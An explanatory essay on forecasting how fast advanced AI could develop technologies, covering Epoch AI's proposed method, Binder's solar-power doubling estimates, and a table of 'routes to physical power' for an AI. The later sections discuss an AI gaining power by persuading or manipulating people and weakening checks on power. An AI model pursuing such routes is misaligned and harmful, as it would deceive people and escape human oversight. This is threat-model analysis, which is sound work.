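Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) complains that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but almost nobody has estimated how hard particular technologies are to develop. The research organisation proposes three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it precisely.
2. Make explicit assumptions about the AI, such as how many copies run, how fast they think and what machines they control.
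3. Estimate how long that AI would take to develop the technology, or what resources it would need.

Nobody can model a superintelligence in detail, but Epoch AI thinks estimates based on weaker systems would still be useful. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could develop nanotechnology within a few years, a billion cleverer ones could too.

Epoch AI cites the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky as evidence that such forecasting can succeed. In 1903 he calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. He was right, but no rocket reached space for another 41 years. The third step is hard because a calculation can show that physics allows a design without showing how many prototypes will fail first. The early simulations for the National Ignition Facility had the same weakness. A useful estimate would need figures for the number of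 rounds, the cases in each round and the outcome lag, and people disagree most about these figures.

Epoch AI could think of only one public example of the kind of work it wants, Binder's estimate for solar power in *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*. Binder starts from the *energy payback time*, the time a power system takes to generate the energy used to build it. This limits how fast energy production can grow. Today's large solar installations have a payback time of about a year, mostly because they contain enough material to last for decades.

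Binder's solar power system only has to last a year. Its panels are plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots would roll out over the ground and staple down. Batteries made largely from iron ore would store power for the night. With 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system generates as much energy as it took to make in about ten days. After adding the energy needed to build the factories and the time each step takes, Binder finds the system could double in size every 16 days. Across his other designs and a range of transport delays, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

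These figures are limits on how fast energy production could grow, and other industries would probably slow that growth. Binder calculates that with today's technology and factories running at emergency levels, a fully automated economy could double about every seven months. Making energy free would shorten the doubling time only to about five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

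The design also contains parts that still need testing. The panels use perovskites, a class of light-absorbing crystals that nobody yet produces at scale in this form. Researchers have run one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours. A one-year test would take 8,760 hours, as long as 23 doublings, so a builder in a hurry would have to start without it. The risk from the catalyst is small, since a simpler one would lower the battery's efficiency only from about 55% to 50%. It would be a much bigger problem if the panels failed after two weeks, but the builder would discover that quickly.

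### Routes to physical power

The routes to physical power differ in how much they depend on slow experiments.

| Route | Examples | Main limits on its pace |
|---|---|---|
| Developing new science | Nanotechnology, new medicines, weather control | Number of rounds, outcome lag, noise |
| Scaling known technology | Robots, factories, energy | Construction time, machinery, materials, power |
| Working through people | Money, persuasion, hiring | Trust, laws, rivals, the number of willing people |

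Slow experiments mainly limit the first route. Builders of robots and factories also run tests, and their first attempts often fail, but they can usually tell when a machine doesn't work and can often try again within days. Their longest waits are for buildings, power supplies and specialised equipment, though very ambitious companies have sometimes shortened these a great deal. For example, Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months.

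An AI that worked through people could start with existing workers, companies and equipment, as in Forethought's first stage. It would also learn quickly, because it could make many offers or arguments at once and people often respond within hours. But people can refuse, and they can use their own AI systems to detect and resist manipulation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists persuading key decision-makers as one way AI could weaken checks on power. Persuasion depends far less than technological progress does on experiments, supply chains and regulation. The paper warns that because these all take time, even superhuman AI may not speed up technology much.

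Progress on one route mostly can't replace progress on another in improving human welfare, since building more solar panels won't cure dementia. The routes are closer to substitutes when the goal is gaining power, because one that works may be enough. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) similarly argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI, because nearly all of them have to improve before growth takes off, but that an attacker can do great damage by breaking only one.

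Industrial growth could also speed up research that depends on experiments. A larger industry could build more laboratories, research aircraft and clinics, which would let an AI run more experiments at once. Forethought expects some fields to accelerate only after the industrial explosion has begun, because they need this equipment first. If an industry ten times larger ran ten times as many drug trials, it might find ten times as many useful drugs, though each trial would take just as long.
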